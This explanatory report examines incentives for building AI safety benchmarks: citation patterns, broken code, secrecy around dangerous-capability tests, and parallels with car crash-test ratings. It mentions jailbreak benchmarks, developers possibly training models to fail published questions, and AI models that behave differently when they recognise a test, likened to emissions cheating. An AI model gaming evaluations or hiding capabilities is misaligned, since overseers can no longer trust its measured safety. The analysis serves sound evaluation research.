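Some benchmarks earn far more citations than others. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* found, as its clearest pattern, that benchmarks with a highly cited author tend to earn more. The rank correlation between a benchmark's citations per day and the highest h-index among its authors was 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings. (A researcher with an h-index of 40 has written 40 papers with at least 40 citations each.)

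Prominent researchers may get more attention for the same work, or they may build better tests. The study can't separate these explanations. If the main reason is attention, a little-known researcher who spots an important gap in safety testing has less incentive to fill it than the test's usefulness would justify. Hiding authors' names from reviewers could help that researcher get a paper accepted, but it won't affect whom people cite afterwards.

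Formal publication may affect citations less than we might expect. The study found no statistically significant difference in citations between benchmarks at leading conferences, at other venues and in preprints, although with so few papers it could easily have missed one. Solanke reports that 36% of the safety benchmarks with a known place of publication exist only as preprints. One of them, a set of harmful requests called AdvBench, has more than 2,600 citations.

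Papers with working code also tended to have more citations. Two doctoral researchers separately tried to run each benchmark on a powerful server, giving up if it still didn't work after four hours, and the study kept the better of their two results. Of the 31 papers, 12 came with code that ran as supplied (the 39% mentioned earlier). By the study's percentages, about nine more ran after repairs, three never ran, and seven had no public code. So half of the 24 benchmarks with code worked straight away, which is still a poor result for tests meant for others to use.

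Benchmarks with code that ran unmodified had significantly more citations per day than benchmarks with no accessible code, while those with code that needed repairs didn't. This is weak evidence that good code earns citations, because the comparison depends on only about seven papers without code, and the study found no significant difference between code that ran unmodified and code that needed repairs. Popularity may also improve the code, if users report bugs that then get fixed.

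Citations were not significantly related to code quality, as measured by an automated checker, or to how often authors updated the code. In the survey, 20 of 42 safety researchers said better code would make them more willing to cite a paper, and 14 said it wouldn't affect their decision. But 36 of the 42 would accept code that ran only after some debugging. Authors therefore have a reason to get their code running, but little reason to improve it further.

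The faults were mostly mundane. Authors hadn't recorded which versions of software libraries their code needed, or had included folder names that existed only on their own computers. Getting a working benchmark to run took about two hours on average. Of the 27 benchmarks with public repositories, 21 relied on OpenAI's software library, and six of those had problems after OpenAI changed how programs call it. The two testers dealt with these failures in different ways, so two research groups could report results on the same safety test after running slightly different versions of it, without anybody noticing.

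Authors also neglect other small jobs, such as writing ethical guidance. Only 6% of the benchmarks had any in their repositories, although many contain dangerous material. The files accompanying JailbreakBench, a widely cited test, include 940 successful jailbreak responses in plain text, without a warning about their use.

Yet safety researchers kept maintaining their benchmarks after publication. They updated benchmark code about twice as often as other researchers updated the code for attacks and defences, and they seemed to answer users' questions sooner, though that result is less certain. Some presumably do it from professional pride, or because they use the tests themselves. But even the oldest papers in the study were less than two years old when the study period ended, and a project's first two years are probably its busiest. Most of the tests in Solanke's catalogue, which goes back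 to 2018, have stale repositories, and 96 have stale datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Many authors may maintain a test while it is new and then move on.

### The comparison with capability benchmarks

These citation figures all compare safety benchmarks with other safety papers or with one another. They therefore show what a safety researcher gains by building a test instead of inventing an attack, but not what a benchmark builder gains by choosing safety over coding or mathematics. The latter choice matters most for explaining why safety tests are scarcer than capability tests.

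A broader comparison from ETO counts against the citation hypothesis. In its database, the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Safety research was growing quickly, so many of its articles were recent and had had little time to be cited.

The gap doesn't mean that an author gains 12 citations by moving into safety. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most safety articles in the database, and well-known institutions tend to attract citations whatever they publish. The average for AI as a whole includes many papers from obscure journals. ETO also didn't report figures for benchmarks, and it defined safety so broadly that a highly cited article on securing image classifiers could raise the safety average. The finding is good evidence that academics don't ignore safety research, but weak evidence about how they treat safety tests.

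A better comparison would match each safety benchmark with a capability benchmark from the same year and conference, by authors of similar standing. MMLU and ETHICS, a test of whether models can predict people's moral judgements, come close to such a pair. Dan Hendrycks and several of the same co-authors presented both at ICLR in 2021, and MMLU has since been cited far more. This is what we would expect if capability benchmarks generally attract more citations. Every developer that reports an MMLU score gives other researchers another reason to use the test.

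But one pair isn't enough to answer the question. MMLU is one of the most successful benchmarks, so nearly any test would look unpopular beside it, including most capability benchmarks. ETHICS is also an imperfect example of a safety test, since a model can correctly identify what people consider wrong and still do it. Adding more pairs of famous tests wouldn't solve this, because tests become famous partly through their citations. The sample would still leave out the many tests that nobody used, and a researcher starting a project risks producing one of these.

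A citation count can also overstate what researchers gain from building a safety benchmark. The paper that introduced AdvBench has 2,600 citations, but it is best known for an automated way of jailbreaking models, and many of the researchers who cite it are probably citing the attack.

A researcher could make a much better comparison with public data by sorting every 2022 and 2023 paper in the NeurIPS track into safety or capability, then comparing the two groups' citations per day with the same rank-based test. Adjusting for the authors' h-index would partly correct for prominence. If capability benchmarks led in 70% of the pairs, citations would be a serious candidate explanation for the shortage of new safety tests. If they led in about half, we could largely rule that explanation out.

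### New tests and working tests

Until somebody makes that comparison, there is little reason to think citations are keeping researchers from building safety benchmarks. Safety benchmarks compare well with other safety papers on citations, and safety's share of conference papers has grown. Researchers have also built around 200 safety benchmarks, which they wouldn't have done if they had nothing to gain.

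Citations may have more effect on which tests they build. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* measures citations per paper, which leaves out how long each benchmark took to build. Suppose a list of 500 jailbreak prompts takes two months to assemble, and a realistic test of how a model behaves during a long task takes a year. If each brings in 30 citations, the list gets 15 per month of work and the realistic test gets 2.5. A researcher who needs publications before a job application will choose the list. This would help explain why most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed rely on triggers prepared in advance. The same is true of capability benchmarks, but there a company may pay for the expensive tests.

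The academic explanation is stronger for upkeep. Conferences give credit for a new test or a publishable discovery about an old one, and regularly maintained benchmarks get no extra citations in the available data. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* adds that research grants tend to be short and that the people who waste time on broken code are often junior researchers with little power to change what their field rewards. The study argues for these points without measuring them, but they are consistent with the large number of stale repositories.

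Academics get equally little credit for maintaining safety tests and capability benchmarks, so low credit can't by itself explain why safety tests would be in worse repair. Companies may have more reason to repair capability benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, organised the repair of SWE-bench because it wanted a reliable measure of a skill that it sells. A university group with a faulty test of social bias is less likely to find a company willing to do the same. A funder could fill that gap fairly cheaply by paying for maintenance, without changing how universities reward research. That would help only with public tests, since a team whose questions are too dangerous to publish may get little academic credit even for building them.

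## How secrecy limits credit for dangerous-capability tests

Researchers who test models for dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking often have to keep their questions private, which makes the tests harder for others to use, check or cite. Some tests with private questions are well known anyway, because their makers publish scores for named models. Test makers seem to get the least public credit when they keep the results private too.

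### Two reasons to keep questions private

The first reason is that models may train on published questions, which can inflate their scores, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns. An inflated score on a coding benchmark makes the developer look better, but on a dangerous-capability evaluation it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a model could answer half of a test's 300 questions without having seen any of them, but its training data included 60 of the questions with their answers. If it gets those 60 right and half of the other 240, it scores 60% instead of 50%. A developer could also make a model look safer than it is by training it to fail the published questions while leaving it able to answer similar ones.

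Holding questions back protects a test only partly. Yu and colleagues point out that models train on more and more of the internet, so their training data may already include examples that testers thought were held out.

The second reason is that some questions could help someone cause harm, especially if they come with answers. Results can raise the same concern. The first International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., January 2025) notes that much of the key evidence on biological risk is classified or confidential, partly because publishing it could draw attention to promising routes to a weapon.

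*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) withheld its attack prompts both to stop developers from fitting models to the test and to avoid spreading attacks that work. These two reasons call for different lengths of secrecy. If the only concern is that models will train on the questions, a test's makers can publish them and receive delayed credit once the test is no longer used. Hazardous questions may need to stay secret for decades.

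### From the first question to the report

Suppose a virologist spends a year writing a 300-question test of dangerous knowledge and keeps the questions and answers private. Other researchers can't reuse her questions, and they can't find mistakes in them as they did with SWE-bench. If 30 of her answers are wrong, a model that knows the right answer to 80% of the questions might score only 72%. A developer that treats 75% as the danger threshold would then release a model whose knowledge exceeds it.

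Outsiders also can't check whether a model can pass a secret test by taking a shortcut. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the example of tests for models that work with genetic sequences. A model can pass some of these tests by using simple features, such as the length of a sequence, without understanding any biology.

Designers of a dangerous-capability test may pay experts to take it so that they can compare the experts with AI models. For *ABC-Bench*, a set of three biology tasks for AI agents, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) collected 175 hours of work from human experts, paying $200 for each completed task. Every model tested beat the median expert on every task for which there was a score. The paper concedes that the comparison may have been unfair because experts had to write code for jobs that biologists would normally do with specialised design tools. Readers can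 judge that objection because the paper describes the tasks. If the tasks were secret, readers would learn only that the models had scored higher.

Outsiders may be unable to repeat a test's results even if they have the questions. Liu and colleagues withheld the prompt for the most sensitive of their three tasks, and three of the eight models refused every attempt at that task. An outsider who obtained the prompt would get the same refusals from those models unless the developer supplied a version without the usual protections.

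A virologist who works on a dangerous-capability test can keep the questions secret and still publish her methods and scores, which gives other researchers a paper to cite. If a contract or classification rule stops her from publishing even those, they have nothing to cite. She can mention the work in a job or grant application, but the committee can't read it, so she depends on references from the few people who have.

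No study seems to have measured how hiring or grant committees treat confidential work, so the size of this loss is unknown. ABC-Bench has six authors, who all work for SecureBio or Active Site, another specialist organisation, and none lists a university. Perhaps people who build restricted tests tend to be those who least need academic papers, although one author list is very weak evidence for that.

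Secrecy doesn't rule out academic publication either. NeurIPS requires authors to release their data, which is hard to do for a hazardous test, but ICML, another leading conference, accepted ABC-Bench with one prompt missing. The academic credit came late, however. Anthropic and OpenAI had been naming ABC-Bench tasks in model documentation since May 2025, about a year before the ICML paper appeared.

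### What different test makers have released

WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, is the most open of the well-known tests. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that private tests were holding back research on reducing misuse. They spent more than $200,000 on an early version with 4,157 questions, which ask about topics close to the dangerous knowledge without revealing it.

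WMDP tests models for dangerous knowledge. Experts first removed any question they considered sensitive. Two more specialists then checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers advised on American export controls. The process removed 122 biology questions, about 7% of those that would otherwise have been included. Anyone can use the remaining questions. Researchers have used them to test methods of removing dangerous knowledge from models, and developers use them to assess risk.

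The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is more restricted. SecureBio publishes models' scores but limits access to the questions. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test covers practical laboratory work, including know-how that scientists learn from colleagues rather than textbooks. SecureBio created it with the Center for AI Safety, and 57 expert virologists helped develop the original 322 questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

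Developers have adopted VCT despite those restrictions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's safety framework, which lists VCT and WMDP among the tests the company uses. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model, includes a second version of VCT with 279 questions. Other researchers also cite VCT, including in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a newer biosecurity test with only two of its 107 items public.

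Government institutes release less. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. It gives the general topics and the average scores of human experts (38% in biology and 48% in chemistry), but the institute doesn't disclose details of high-risk tasks. The report combines results from many models into trends and isn't meant to compare particular models or developers, so readers can learn that the best models now beat people with doctorates but can't look up how a given model did.

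In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found that developers often present results from privately built tests with little documentation. Even a test with a familiar name may differ from the published version. OpenAI, for example, changed a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one before using it on o3. This probably improved the test, but outsiders can't repeat the new version unless OpenAI fully documents the changes.

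A published pass mark can also mean little if the questions are unpublished. xAI worked with SecureBio on an internal set of harmless and restricted queries, and its framework requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted ones. How demanding that standard is depends on whether the queries are subtle or easy for any decent filter to recognise.

### Private questions or private results

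Some capability benchmarks are famous even though many of their questions are private. Epoch AI keeps most FrontierMath problems private, and the ARC Prize Foundation holds back the tasks it uses for official ARC-AGI scores.

| Test | Questions | Scores for named models | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Public after filtering | Public | Anyone |
| VCT | Private | Public | SecureBio and selected users |
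| ABC-Bench | One of three prompts withheld | Public | SecureBio and some developers |
| The British institute's question sets | Private | Combined into trends | The institute |
| Developers' internal tests | Mostly private | Often public, for the developer's own models | The developer |
| FrontierMath | Mostly private | Public | Epoch AI and OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI | Practice tasks public, test tasks private | Public | ARC Prize Foundation, for official scores |

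FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and VCT are well known even though they have private questions. Each has public scores for models from several developers, so a journalist or rival can use the results without seeing the test. Companies' internal tests often have public scores too, but usually only for one company's models, so nobody can use them to rank developers. System cards also rarely name the employee who built a particular test.

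VCT and the British biology set are the most similar pair in the table. Both contain roughly 300 questions, compare models with human experts and have restricted access. Developers name VCT in their own safety documents, while the British set is called only "Biology QA" and other organisations can't run it. This suggests that test makers lose more credit by withholding scores and limiting who can run a test than by keeping its questions private.

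But SecureBio both publishes scores and lets developers use its test, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two brings credit. The institute may also not be seeking this kind of credit, since its job is to inform ministers and its staff don't need citations to keep their jobs. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI may be unrepresentative too, because they are two of the most successful benchmarks in AI. Other capability tests with private questions may have public scores that nobody reads.

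Developers publicise capability benchmarks by advertising high scores, but they have less reason to advertise high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio has had to publicise its own results, and now runs a public dashboard of all its model scores, covering nine companies and more than three years.

### Ways to restore some of the credit

Publishing scores for private tests is probably the easiest remedy, but it carries a security risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that publicity about dangerous skills can attract the wrong attention, and an attacker could use a ranking to choose a model. Scores alone also give other scientists little to check. In the MLCommons study, jailbreak prompts raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that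 these models may be robust, may have misunderstood the altered prompts or may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Errors in the automated grading are another possibility. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the prompts and answers.

A public set of proxy questions, such as WMDP, allows much more checking. Li and colleagues used the 122 questions they had removed from the public set to test whether the remaining ones were a reasonable substitute. Two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after the researchers tried to remove their hazardous knowledge. This result is encouraging, but it covers only biology and two fairly small models from 2023. A developer that has had the public questions for years could also train a model to do badly on them without removing the more dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues add that a high score doesn't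 prove a model is dangerous, because the model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan.

AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, divided between a public practice set and a private official set used for grading. This split lets outsiders study the practice prompts without letting developers simply memorise the official ones. MLCommons still has to persuade readers that the two sets are alike.

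A methods paper can leave out dangerous details and still be useful when most of the test is harmless. The ABC-Bench paper withholds one prompt but reports the scoring rules, expert results and refusal rates. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. This adds little security risk if the body is careful, but other scientists have to trust its judgement, and a hurried reviewer could approve a bad test.

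Test transcripts are harder to share. They may reveal information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in a model's protections, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The paper suggests that companies redact transcripts, limit high-risk reports to testers with strong security, or use non-disclosure agreements. A non-disclosure agreement lets a tester do better work but may prevent the tester from telling anyone about it.

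Another option is to publish the testing software and keep the tasks private. Liu and colleagues ran ABC-Bench on Inspect, free software from the British institute that gives models tasks and records what they do. The institute gets public credit for Inspect while keeping its own hazardous tasks private. Evaluators can also get credit for sharing methods. In its report, the institute credits METR for the method it uses to measure the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. Sharing software gives away few secrets, although models might learn to recognise a test from the way common software presents it. Anyone can check whether the software works, but outsiders can't check the quality of the private tasks.

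Vetted access lets some outsiders check the questions. MLCommons restricts its attack records to authorised auditors and trusted researchers. SecureBio uses a request form for the collection of biology papers that accompanies WMDP. Applicants give their names, institutions and collaborators, and promise not to pass the papers on without permission. Vetting like this favours people with a recognised employer, and the owner of a test could turn away its most likely critics.

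Each additional user also makes a leak more likely. If each team holding a copy had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 5% with five teams and about 39% with 50. A few independent reviewers could find many of a test's mistakes at fairly small risk, but five teams won't produce the hundreds of citations that a popular public benchmark earns.

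Reviewers could give credit more directly by using the independent statements that McCaslin and colleagues recommend to name the people who built a restricted test and say how good it is. The virologist could then attach a public statement to a grant application without publishing her questions. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that benchmarks accept attacks from outside contributors and credit them by name.

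## How car safety ratings became a selling point and whether AI ratings can

Developers would have a stronger reason to pay for safety tests if customers chose models partly on safety. The history of crash tests suggests that safety sells once somebody independent measures it and publishes a score buyers can understand, though carmakers insisted for years that it didn't. But car ratings have done much less for people outside the car, and many of the worst harms from AI would fall on people who aren't customers.

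### Ford's 1956 campaign

In September 1955, Ford began advertising its new cars partly on their safety. Every car had stronger door latches, a steering wheel designed to absorb force in a crash, and a mirror with a plastic backing to reduce flying glass. Seat belts and crash padding cost extra. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it for safety. But Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales that winter, and in late January Ford's management told its publicity staff to play safety down. By late summer, the advertisements had stopped mentioning it. The industry concluded from Ford's campaign that safety doesn't sell.

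Ronan disagrees. About 45% of buyers ordered the padding, whereas 25% had ordered an automatic transmission in its first year and 4% power steering. Between 11% and 14% ordered seat belts, depending on which of Ronan's figures we use, and Ford's suppliers couldn't keep up. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while General Motors, which owned Chevrolet, stayed at 50.8%.

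These figures make it hard to call the campaign a disaster, but they don't show that it won customers. Chevrolet had restyled its cars and Ford had hardly changed its own, so Ford might have lost ground without the safety advertising. Some Ford officials believed that the campaign had sold about 200,000 extra cars, but nobody can check this. The orders for padding show that many Ford buyers would pay a little for safety, but not that they would have bought a Chevrolet if Ford hadn't offered it. Ronan relies on the campaigner Ralph Nader for the allegation that General Motors executives pressed Ford to drop the subject.

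Buyers in 1956 had no good way to judge carmakers' safety claims. Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, bought 39 brands of seat belt and found that two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards. The failures included belts that Chevrolet and three other makes sold as optional equipment. Ford sent its dealers photographs comparing crashed Fords with crashed Chevrolets, but customers had reason to doubt the comparison because Ford may have picked photographs that favored its own cars.

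### Tests that carmakers didn't control

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began publishing crash-test results by make and model in 1979. Joan Claybrook, who led the agency at the time, described how the programme began in a speech published by NRSPP, an Australian road-safety body. Federal law required cars to protect people in a 30 mph crash, and raising that speed was politically impossible. So NHTSA crashed cars at 35 mph, which involves about 36% more energy, and published the results.

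NHTSA had no budget for the 35 mph tests, so it used money meant for enforcing the 30 mph standard. A car that passed at 35 mph also met the legal standard. If a car failed, NHTSA tested it again at 30 mph.

Small Japanese cars did worse than small American ones in the first tests. Claybrook had warned the Japanese companies that she would publish the results, and they had statements ready about how they were improving their cars when she did. The programme became the New Car Assessment Program, or NCAP. When she offered a free booklet of results on a popular television show, 450,000 viewers asked for it. Leaders of the American car industry complained in person to the transportation secretary, and Claybrook's successor stopped publishing the booklet. Claybrook is not a neutral witness, but the complaints suggest that the companies expected the results to influence customers.

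The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by insurers, started its own crash tests in 1995. Insurers pay many of the costs of accidents, so they gain when drivers switch to safer cars, and they lose nothing when a carmaker's cars score poorly.

Euro NCAP's founding members included the British, Swedish and Dutch governments, the international motoring federation FIA and a British motoring organisation, according to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP*. Its first results, published in February 1997, covered seven small cars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three stars out of four, four others earned two, and the popular Rover 100 earned one. Manufacturers said the tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*, but Volvo's S40 did so five months later.

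The Rover 100 is the most famous case of a rating that hurt a product, but it is weak evidence about how buyers respond to ratings in general. Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* says that the car's sales collapsed and that Rover withdrew it within six months, but gives no sales figures. The car was a reworked 1980 model and was probably near the end of its life anyway. The four cars with two stars stayed on the market.

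### How a crash becomes a rating

Each year NHTSA tests cars it expects will sell in large numbers and cars with a new structure or better safety equipment, according to *Vehicle Safety*, a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. A manufacturer therefore can't hide a bad result by declining to take part, which removes much of the problem of voluntary disclosure. Taxpayers fund NHTSA's tests, and insurers fund the IIHS's. Carmakers can pay Euro NCAP to test a car, but Euro NCAP sets the procedure.

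NHTSA introduced its stars for 1994 models. *The New Car Assessment Program* (1995) explains that they rest on estimates of how likely a given impact is to injure somebody. In the original frontal test, instruments in a dummy measured the forces on its head and chest, and NHTSA converted each measurement into a chance of serious injury. The chance of at least one such injury is

P = 1 − (1 − P_head) × (1 − P_chest)

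If the chance is 6% for the head and 12% for the chest, the combined chance is about 17%. A car needed 10% or less for five stars and 20% or less for four, so this car would have earned four.

The IIHS bases its ratings on many more measurements. In the original side test, a 1,500 kg barrier hits the car at about 31 mph. Engineers measure how far the pillar beside the driver moves inwards and what happens to four parts of the dummy's body. Each body part is scored from good to poor and gets the worst of its scores. A system of demerits then combines these with the score for the car's structure. Cars that do well enough across all the institute's tests earn a "Top Safety Pick" award.

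Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020) found evidence in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* that buyers respond to this award and ignore the more detailed scores behind it. A simple award is easy to use, but it discards information, and a carmaker gains nothing by exceeding the threshold. In a simulation, replacing the award with a continuous score based on the risk of death led buyers to choose safer cars, which reduced deaths by 7.4% if prices stayed the same and 5.2% if carmakers adjusted them. Even a yes-or-no award reduced deaths by 3.8% if it went to the cars with the lowest estimated risk.

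### What ratings changed

A car that wins a safety award may also be better in other ways, so a simple comparison of sales can't show whether the award itself attracts buyers. To address this, Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, used the changes that the IIHS makes to its award rules nearly every year. In 2018, for example, the award ignored one of the eight tests, but in 2019 a car had to score at least "acceptable" on it. A car with a poor result on that test could therefore win the award in 2018 and lose it in 2019 without any change in its crash performance.

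Duong and Scott used Texas registrations from 2014 to 2019 to compare cars that had the same test results but were judged under different award rules. They found that winning the award raised demand for a model by about 11%, which would take a typical model's market share from 0.6% to about 0.66%. Some of the increase probably comes from dealers and manufacturers promoting the award, so it is a good measure of what a carmaker gains, though a poor one of what buyers think. The evidence on prices is weaker because it comes from a simulation. Liu and colleagues found that cars that a continuous score revealed to be much less safe became about 10% cheaper, but no carmaker has had to decide whether to cut prices in response to such a score.

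Carmakers also changed their designs. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014) examines the start of the IIHS tests in 1995, which the industry knew about in advance. An unusually large number of models had major redesigns that year. Among cars designed before 1995, newer designs did no better in the tests than older ones, but after 1995 each year's designs tended to do better than the previous year's.

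The risk of death followed the same pattern. The study used American accidents from 1991 to 2011 in which at least one driver died, and adjusted for the drivers, the cars' weight, airbags, seat belts and drink-driving. Because companies might have hurried a redesign to prepare for the tests, it predicted each model's redesign date from its usual schedule. The improvement after 1995 implied a 10% fall in driver deaths in head-on collisions, about a fifth of the actual fall. Other changes that began in the mid-1990s could explain some of the improvement, but we would expect a flat trend followed by a steady improvement if the tests had an effect.

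The largest estimate comes from the IIHS itself. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, put the number of lives saved at 48,352 between 1999 and 2024. They calculated each test's effect in a given year as

lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

D is the number of deaths that year, and E is how much lower the death rate is in cars rated good. G is the share of rated cars on the road with a good rating, and G₀ is that share when the test began. With 1,000 deaths, a death rate 40% lower in good cars, and a rise in their share from 10% to 60%, the formula gives 263 lives saved.

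The calculation assumes that without the tests, the share of good cars would have stayed at its starting level for as long as 26 years. Some cars would surely have improved anyway. Safer drivers may also choose safer cars. Liu and colleagues estimate that driving habits alone make people who drive cars with the award about 22% less likely to die. Schumacher and colleagues found that belted occupants of cars rated good in the original frontal test had a death rate 19% lower than others. The figures concern different ratings, so the comparison is rough, but some of the benefit credited to the cars could come from their drivers' habits.

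### Separating ratings from regulation

Federal safety standards were also changing cars in the same years. Schumacher and colleagues tried to remove the standards' effect by counting only cars with side airbags and electronic stability control once the federal rules on them had been published. This lowered their estimate only from 54,887 to 52,937 lives saved, and analysing belted and unbelted people separately brought it down to 48,352. But comparing cars with the same equipment doesn't remove the effect of other improvements that companies would have made without a rating.

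Regulation has probably saved far more lives than the institute's tests. Schumacher and colleagues cite a 2024 NHTSA report estimating that half a century of safety improvements saved 40,348 lives in 2019, about half of them through seat belts. The report credits federal standards with most of the improvements. The institute itself estimates that its tests saved an average of about 1,900 lives a year.

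Ratings can still push companies beyond what the law requires. When the government strengthened its rule on roof strength in 2009, a car that only met the new minimum would have earned a "marginal" rating from the IIHS. A good rating required a roof that could withstand four times the car's weight. By 2022, nearly every new car had a good rating, and the IIHS ended the test.

Car safety ratings have been least effective at improving protection for people outside the car. In Euro NCAP's first round, no car scored more than two points for protecting pedestrians. According to an archived European Commission page, cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer for their occupants in collisions with other cars than cars with two stars or no rating. But the same page describes the industry's response on pedestrian protection as very poor. Fewer than 7% of tested cars had earned three stars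 for it, and the Commission expected improvement only when new legislation took effect. The testers, publicity and cars were the same in both cases, and the main difference was that pedestrian protection benefits someone other than the buyer.

Weight raises a similar problem. A heavier car protects its occupants but endangers people in the other car, and American frontal ratings leave weight out by comparing only cars of similar weight. Duong and Scott calculated that if the ratings included weight, buyers would protect themselves by choosing new cars about seven pounds heavier for every 100 pounds added to the average car on the road. The resulting deaths in other cars could cost up to $215 million. Giving buyers more information about their own risk could therefore make the roads more dangerous.

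### Designing to the test

Carmakers have sometimes improved what the tests measure and little else. In 2012, the IIHS introduced a frontal test in which only a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. In 2016, the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side, and only one would have earned a good rating. It started rating the passenger side the following year.

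A crash test can also lead manufacturers to design for unusual crashes. *A market systems analysis of the U.S. sport utility vehicle market* notes that manufacturers have an incentive to optimise their cars for the 35 mph frontal test, although about 98% of frontal crashes in the United States happen at lower speeds. A seat belt tuned for a severe crash might be too stiff for a milder one.

Ratings also lose value when nearly everyone does well. The Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019) calls this problem "starflation". Testers can make the tests harder, as developers do when they replace a capability benchmark that the leading models have mastered. NHTSA has often been slow to do so.

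Car ratings are still useful even though carmakers design to the test, because the measurements are related to injury. Schumacher and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Farmer of collisions between cars of the same type. In head-on crashes, the driver of a car rated good had 74% lower odds of dying than the driver of one rated poor, though the uncertainty range was 28% to 91%.

### Does AI meet the same conditions?

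Car safety ratings seem to have worked because buyers were themselves at risk, the tests were independent and comparable, the scores were simple, and designs changed slowly. AI meets some of these conditions, at least for some harms.

Some AI failures hurt the customer, as a crash hurts the driver. A company's AI agent can delete its records, or a chatbot can give a customer's child dangerous advice. But a rating of whether a model helps strangers make weapons is more like a car's pedestrian score, because it mainly measures the danger to people other than the buyer.

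Independent tests of AI exist, but testers have less freedom than the IIHS. Anyone can buy a car and crash it without the manufacturer's permission, whereas AI testers have to work within developers' terms of service. A crash tester can also buy the same car that customers drive, but the version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second on Arena wasn't the one Meta released.

AI ratings are even harder to compare because a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. This makes them more like car emissions tests than crash tests, since a car's software can recognise a test and its frame can't. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them, and regulators took years to find out.

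An AI model can easily be given a simple safety grade, but the grade is hard to make meaningful. Car testers can check their scores against decades of data on road deaths. Nobody has a comparable record of harm caused by AI models, so a buyer can't know whether a model graded B causes half as much harm as one graded C. AI models also have more varied uses than cars. A hospital and a games company may need different things from the same model, so a single grade could mislead both.

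AI models are replaced too quickly for a rating system as slow as the one for cars. A car's basic structure may stay on sale for five years or more, but GPT-6 Astra had a successor after 11 weeks. Automated tests partly solve this, because a tester can rerun thousands of prompts in much less time than it takes to prepare a crash test. But the results of tests that need experts or long observation could be out of date before anyone reads them.

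### Three AI ratings

The closest thing to a crash-test rating for AI is AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It sends a model prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, privacy, suicide and weapons of mass destruction. Automated evaluators check whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. The model's grade depends on how its share of rule-breaking answers compares with that of a reference system built from small, freely available models.

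| Grade | Share of bad answers | If the reference system gives 2% bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference | Above 6% |

In the first published results, from December 2024, no model received an "excellent" rating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received "very good" and GPT-4o received "good." Their developers have long since replaced both models.

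AILuminate has a simple scale and private questions, and it applies the same method to everyone. It is less independent than the car programmes, because large AI developers belong to the consortium. It also tests models mainly with single requests that an ordinary user might make, and MLCommons' own jailbreak study showed that a model can do well on these and still fail under attack. Developers have helped build the benchmark, but they don't seem to compete over its grades the way carmakers compete for stars. There doesn't seem to be any study of whether the grades affect sales.

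The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies instead of models. For its AI Safety Index, it gathers public documents and questionnaire answers. Independent experts then use these to grade each company in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling much more powerful AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five other companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

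This index covers harms to the public that AILuminate mostly misses. But a grade for a company can't help a buyer choose between two of its models. Much of the evidence also concerns policies and documents, which are easier to produce than safe behaviour. The institute led a 2023 call for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so a company with a bad grade can dismiss the institute as an opponent. Most of the eight companies answered the questionnaire, which suggests they care somewhat about the result. When Reuters asked xAI about its grade, the news agency got what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". The index may matter more to journalists, employees and politicians than to customers.

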